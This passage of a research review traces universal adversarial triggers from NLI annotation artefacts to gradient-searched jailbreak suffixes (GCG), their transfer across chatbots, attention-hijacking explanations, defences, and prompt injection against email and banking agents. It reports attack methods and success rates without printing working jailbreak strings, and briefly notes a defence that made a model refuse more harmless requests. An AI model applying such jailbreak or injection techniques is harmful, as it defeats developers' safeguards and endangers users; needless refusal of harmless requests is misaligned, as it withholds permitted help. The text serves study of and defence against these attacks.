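"Nobody" probably worked because of how people wrote the SNLI data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Although the hypothesis should give almost no clue to the label without the premise, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

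Crowdworkers had to write hypotheses quickly and fell into habits. They often made a contradiction by adding a negation, or by saying that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The example in their instructions did the same and may have suggested the idea. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts.

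They measured the link between a word and a label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, and a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of which are contradictions. The word appears in contradictions 2.7 times as often as it would by chance (0.9 / 0.333), so its PMI is log 2.7, or about 1. A word unrelated to the label has a PMI of log 1 = 0.

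Models trained on SNLI appear to rely on these patterns. ESIM, one of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, scored 92.6% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 71.3% on the rest. DA scored 92.4% and 69.4%.

Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word by its PMI with each label and found most of their trigger words near the top. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word for contradiction. Exceptions included "conspicuous", which was only in the 22nd percentile for entailment. They also used words with high PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search. DA's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

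Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) argued in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* that adding a word such as "nobody" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the model is right to change its answer. They used the trigger search on a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negation words.

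They then changed the search to also favour words that kept the claim's meaning, as judged by a second model. On supported claims, the original triggers meant to make the model answer "refutes" had lowered its F1 score (calculated here from labels, not word overlap) from 93.8 to 6.0. The new triggers lowered it only to 70.2. Much of the original attack's success on those claims may therefore have come from changing their meaning.

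This objection also applies to "nobody" on SNLI. Unlike Jia and Liang, who had people check their altered paragraphs, Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered pairs. But the objection does not explain the errors caused by "tv", because putting "tv" in front of "There are animals outdoors" makes the sentence clumsy but hardly makes it contradict a caption about dogs in a field. So the 99.43% figure probably overstates the rate of real errors, and the results for words like "tv" are better evidence that the models learned the correlations.

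Triggers may have worked less well on contradictions because of another shortcut. Models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise, and a fixed trigger cannot raise that overlap for every pair. Wallace and colleagues only suspect this explanation, but DA's predictions are consistent with it. When "joyously" was added to contradictions, DA labelled 29.0% of them neutral, up from 10.1%, and almost none entailment, down from 5.1%.

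Similar patterns turn up in newer data. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, still gives "Nobody is sleeping" as a hypothesis that invites the label "contradiction" whatever the premise. Having language models write the hypotheses does not solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier that was trained on SNLI and saw only the hypothesis was right 72% of the time on SNLI and 88% on pairs elicited from GPT-4.

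### Question words in SQuAD

Word correlations explain much less on SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues measured which words tend to appear within four tokens of the right answer for each question type. "Because" ranked first among words before answers to "why" questions, and the "why" trigger contains it. But the "who" trigger contains "how", which never appears just before the answer to a "who" question in the data. They also built twenty strings for each question type by randomly combining top-ranked words. The best strings worked only slightly better than the false answer alone, and the best "why" string never succeeded on BiDAF.

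Shortening each question to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", gave a better clue. The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and on 96% of "why" questions. With no other words to match, BiDAF apparently chose the false answer because it was the right type and the words around it resembled those around a real answer. The other words in a full question can match text elsewhere in the passage, which may be why the success rates on full questions stayed below 50%.

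The order of the surrounding words also mattered. Shuffling them lowered the average success rate of one "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7%, but a "where" trigger's rate fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%. Moving the triggers to the end of the paragraph strengthened the "why" trigger and weakened the other three. AddSent adds a sentence that resembles a particular question, whereas a universal trigger can only exploit what all questions of a type have in common, so the two attacks rely on different weaknesses.

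### How practical the attack is

The gradient search needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the target. Short sentiment triggers may not require white-box access at all. Arockiaraj and colleagues drew words at random from the vocabulary and kept those that gave the best loss, which requires only the model's output probabilities. This cut accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%, compared with 8.6% for the gradient search. The gap was larger on negative reviews, where random search cut accuracy to 20.3% and gradient search to 9.3%. However, these triggers could include sentiment words, and good ones are easy to find. Random search may do much worse on a longer trigger or a harder task.

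Most triggers are also nonsense, so people notice them easily. Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted the search to common sequences of parts of speech and penalised strings to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. This produced readable phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and accuracy on positive reviews fell to as low as 4%. But that phrase is a strongly negative opinion, so a reader might not agree that the review is still positive. Rajeev and colleagues found their readable remarks about cats and savings without using gradients. The remarks also sometimes made models write more. OpenAI's o1 wrote over 1.5 times as much as it did without them in 26.4% of cases, though some of that is probably ordinary variation.

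Being universal can also make an attack easier to detect. Le and colleagues trained classifiers to respond strongly to planted words, so that an attacker's search would find those words or similar ones. A second model then checked the classifier's internal values for signs of these words. It detected up to 99% of trigger attacks and in most cases raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of ordinary texts.

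The evidence on transfer is narrow, because the SNLI models that Wallace and colleagues compared were all trained on SNLI, and the question-answering models on SQuAD. Models trained on the same examples can pick up the same artefacts, so a trigger that exploits an artefact should work on all of them. Wallace and colleagues left it to future research to test whether a trigger would work on a model trained on other data. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that triggers transferred inconsistently among 13 chat models.

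## How the trigger search reached research on chatbot jailbreaks

A year after Wallace and colleagues used their search to make models fail, a related team used it to make models do better. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AUTOPROMPT*, adapted the 2019 search to draw knowledge out of BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learn by filling in missing words. Wallace was a co-author. To test whether such a model could already judge film reviews, they gave it a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank. They chose some words to stand for each label and added up their probabilities:

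p(positive) = sum of p(blank = w) over the words w that stand for "positive"

If "marvelous" has a probability of 0.20 and "wonderful" 0.15, and no other words stand for "positive", then the probability of "positive" is 0.35. The search looks for the tokens that most raise the probability of the right label across many reviews, whereas the 2019 search looked for tokens that raised the probability of a wrong label.

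With the trigger "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 82.3%. Shin and colleagues regard such scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, since a badly worded prompt can hide knowledge. But the search used labelled reviews, so the choice of tokens may account for a little of the accuracy.

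Jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse, originated separately from the trigger search. People wrote the early ones by hand. Carlini and colleagues recall users who told ChatGPT they were researchers studying harmful output. Attacks like this don't require gradients or access to the model's internals.

### Why earlier searches failed on chatbots

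In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues asked whether automated searches could do the same. They tested ARCA, a stronger successor to the 2019 search, on three models. An attack succeeded if the model produced a chosen toxic word or phrase during an otherwise ordinary conversation. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Model | Training | Added text before the question | Added text after the question |
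|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Not a chatbot | 67 | 84 |
| LLaMA | Chat, no safety training | 2 | 61 |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety training | 6 | 8 |

The fall from 84% to 8% could be due to a weak search rather than to safety training. When the added text came before the question, the attack did no better on LLaMA, which had no safety training, than on Vicuna.

To find out, they built test cases with known solutions. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but an opening bracket before the name can make it close the bracket instead. They tried huge numbers of contexts to find some that produced a very rare continuation, then checked whether ARCA could find any context with the same effect. It succeeded in 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when they let it use ten times as many tokens. They ran this test only on GPT-2, because trying so many contexts takes a lot of computation,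 but a search that misses known solutions there is unlikely to be reliable on a chatbot. A failed attack therefore did not prove a model safe, and they conjectured that a better search would succeed.

### The 2023 jailbreak search

The next month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a better search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes a chatbot more likely to comply with many harmful requests. They call it "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt method".

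They compared the two searches on two tasks. One was to make the model produce an exact harmful text. The other was to find a single string that made it attempt to comply with 100 requests not used in the search. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Search | Vicuna, exact text | Llama 2, exact text | Vicuna, unseen requests | Llama 2, unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 98 | 35 |
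| GCG | 88 | 57 | 98 | 84 |

On unseen requests to Vicuna, the 2020 search did as well as the new one, so better searching cannot be the only reason this attack worked where ARCA had failed. The easier goal probably mattered too. Carlini and colleagues had required the model to produce particular words, whereas any attempt to comply now counted as a success. On Llama 2, which was harder to attack, the new search did much better than the old one.

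Jailbreaks also avoid the objection that a trigger such as "nobody" may change the right answer. Zou and colleagues point out that no added text should make a chatbot answer a harmful request, so even a gibberish attack can expose a real failure.

Zou et al. (2023) then tried strings built on small open models against commercial chatbots. They tried four strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. With no string added, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. Like AddSent, this method keeps the best of several attempts, and no single short string did better than 47.4% on GPT-3.5 or 34.5% on GPT-4. All these chatbots are now obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest.

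### The dispute over "universal"

Wallace and colleagues called a trigger universal if it worked on many inputs. After 2023, the word also came to describe strings that worked on many models. Meade and colleagues disputed the claim that the strings worked so widely across models. They built strings using the same groups of models as Zou and colleagues, tried them on 13 open models, and measured how much each string raised the share of harmful answers, using a separate model as judge.

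The strings worked on some models and failed on others. The average increase in the rate of harmful answers was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three on preferences, meaning comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, and strings built on the larger model did not work on the smaller one. Even on the larger model itself, strings built on it raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. These failures are striking because the strings were tested on the same requests used to build them.

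Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have changed its models by then, since Zou and colleagues had warned the company before publishing. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search does not reliably find a string that works everywhere, not that no such string exists. On models trained only by imitating example answers, most of their strings worked on new kinds of harmful request. The evidence therefore supports "universal" in the 2019 sense, at least for weakly protected models, much better than in the later sense.

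In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. They tested prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. They built attack strings using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, kept those that had worked on it at least once, and tried them on other models. The table shows success rates in per cent.

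| Target | Strings built for one task | Strings built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | under 2 | under 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

These rates show that a string can keep much of its effect within a family of models and lose nearly all of it outside that family. They are not directly comparable with the jailbreak results, because the model had to carry out a specific action and not merely start to comply. They also come from models that have since been replaced.

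### What makes a string transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that their strings worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They also trained the imitator on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep its safety training. Although the training answers contained nothing harmful, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated in all three pairs tested.

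They also measured how similar the models' internal representations were. For each request, they found which other requests each model represented most similarly, then compared the two lists:

similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If one model's nearest neighbours are requests A, B and C, and the other's are B, C and D, the lists share two of four distinct requests, so the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The actual measure pools the lists for 10,000 requests. Imitation raised one pair's similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Across 20 open models, no very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity is not its only cause.

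Shared data may have a similar effect. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained pairs of models on data with controlled amounts of overlap. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, cite it as evidence that overlap increases both similarity and transfer. But in their own experiments, the relationship between similarity and the transfer of GCG strings depended on whether the models came from the same family. Within families, the two had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. Across families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models tended to show slightly less transfer. Shared training probably explains part of the transfer between related models, but it does not reliably predict transfer in general.

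Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at what the strings do inside a model. They built on earlier work that had found a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal representations of harmful and harmless requests:

v = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

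A request's refusal score is found by multiplying each number in its representation by the matching number in v and adding the results. If the averages are (5, 2) and (1, 2), then v = (4, 0), and a harmful request at (4, 3) scores 4 × 4 + 3 × 0 = 16. If adding a string moves the request to (1, 5), its score drops by 12 to 4, which moves it away from refusal.

They built 10,000 strings on each of four small models. Strings with a larger push worked on more requests, and requests that began with a lower refusal score were easier to attack. How similar two requests were in meaning only weakly predicted whether a string built for one would work on the other. Strings built on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than strings built on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

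### Why some strings work on many requests

A string built for a single request sometimes works on hundreds of others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) built 1,200 such strings on Gemma 2 and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Before a chatbot answers, it processes a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of its reply. These tokens receive information from everything before them. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the attack string to these tokens, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect.

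They then measured how much each part of the input contributed to the last of these tokens. If c is the contribution of one part and Y is the sum of all the contributions, then:

dominance = (c · Y) / (Y · Y)

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose a string contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). Then their sum Y is (4, 0), the string's dominance is 12/16 = 0.75, and the rest has 0.25. Successful strings had unusually high dominance, while the contribution of the harmful request nearly disappeared in the later layers of the network. Strings with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. This correlation is moderate, so dominance explains only part of why some strings work on more requests than others.

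This finding led to a defence that needs no retraining. It reduces the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the final tokens to a tenth of their strength. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most one percentage point. But the test used strings built against undefended models, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find strings that get past it.

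### Other defences

From 2023 onwards, several groups proposed filtering out unnatural text, because most of these strings are gibberish. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website already seemed to screen messages before they reached the model. They doubted such filters would keep working, since people attacking image classifiers had learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. A filter for unnatural text also doesn't stop jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. Angell and colleagues still favour separate classifiers that check for harmful content, because developers can update them without changing the chatbot.

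Wertheizer and colleagues instead retrained the chatbot so that its representations of harmful requests differed from another model's. On five older open models, this cut the success rate of transferred strings to 1.1% or less. For Mistral 7B, the rate had been 36%. Some of the defended models' answers, such as descriptions of invented devices, sounded cooperative but contained nothing usable, and the researchers counted these as failed attacks.

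They argue that the method works because it removes a structure that models share, but one of their own tests weakens this explanation. When they left out the part of the training that separates the two models' representations, no transferred attack on Mistral succeeded, but the model refused far more harmless requests. The other parts of the training, which include a push towards refusal, were therefore enough to stop the attacks. Separating the representations seems to have done more to prevent refusals of harmless requests than to stop attacks.

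The defence was also weaker against attacks aimed directly at the defended models. A method that rewrites requests in plain language still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50%.

Longer reasoning might also help by giving a model more chance to detect a problem. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was somewhat harder to attack than the ordinary one, but strings from the smaller model still succeeded more than a fifth of the time.

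### Prompt injection

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this in 2019 with the example of an attacker who alters a web page so that a question-answering system gives malicious answers. The danger is greater with agents, models that can send emails, make payments or change files. An agent reads its developer's rules, its user's request and any retrieved web page as one sequence of tokens, with only markers to separate them. Instructions hidden in the page can therefore compete with the user's.

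Hofer and colleagues tested this with 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. Against Qwen3-4B, GCG strings built for many tasks succeeded 24.1% of the time. TAP, in which one language model writes and revises readable instructions for another, succeeded 45.2% of the time and needed no access to the target's internals.

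Gradients had made the 2019 search practical, but they seemed to add nothing here. On the two systems used to compare the methods, choosing replacement tokens at random succeeded about 33% of the time, while using gradients succeeded about 25% of the time. Arockiaraj and colleagues had similarly found that random search worked almost as well as gradient search on positive film reviews.

GPT-5 was much more resistant, and the best attack succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts. But over repeated attempts with four separately built versions, that attack succeeded at least once on 30% of the combinations. For an agent with access to someone's email or bank account, the 30% figure may be more relevant, because an attacker can plant many messages and needs only one to work.
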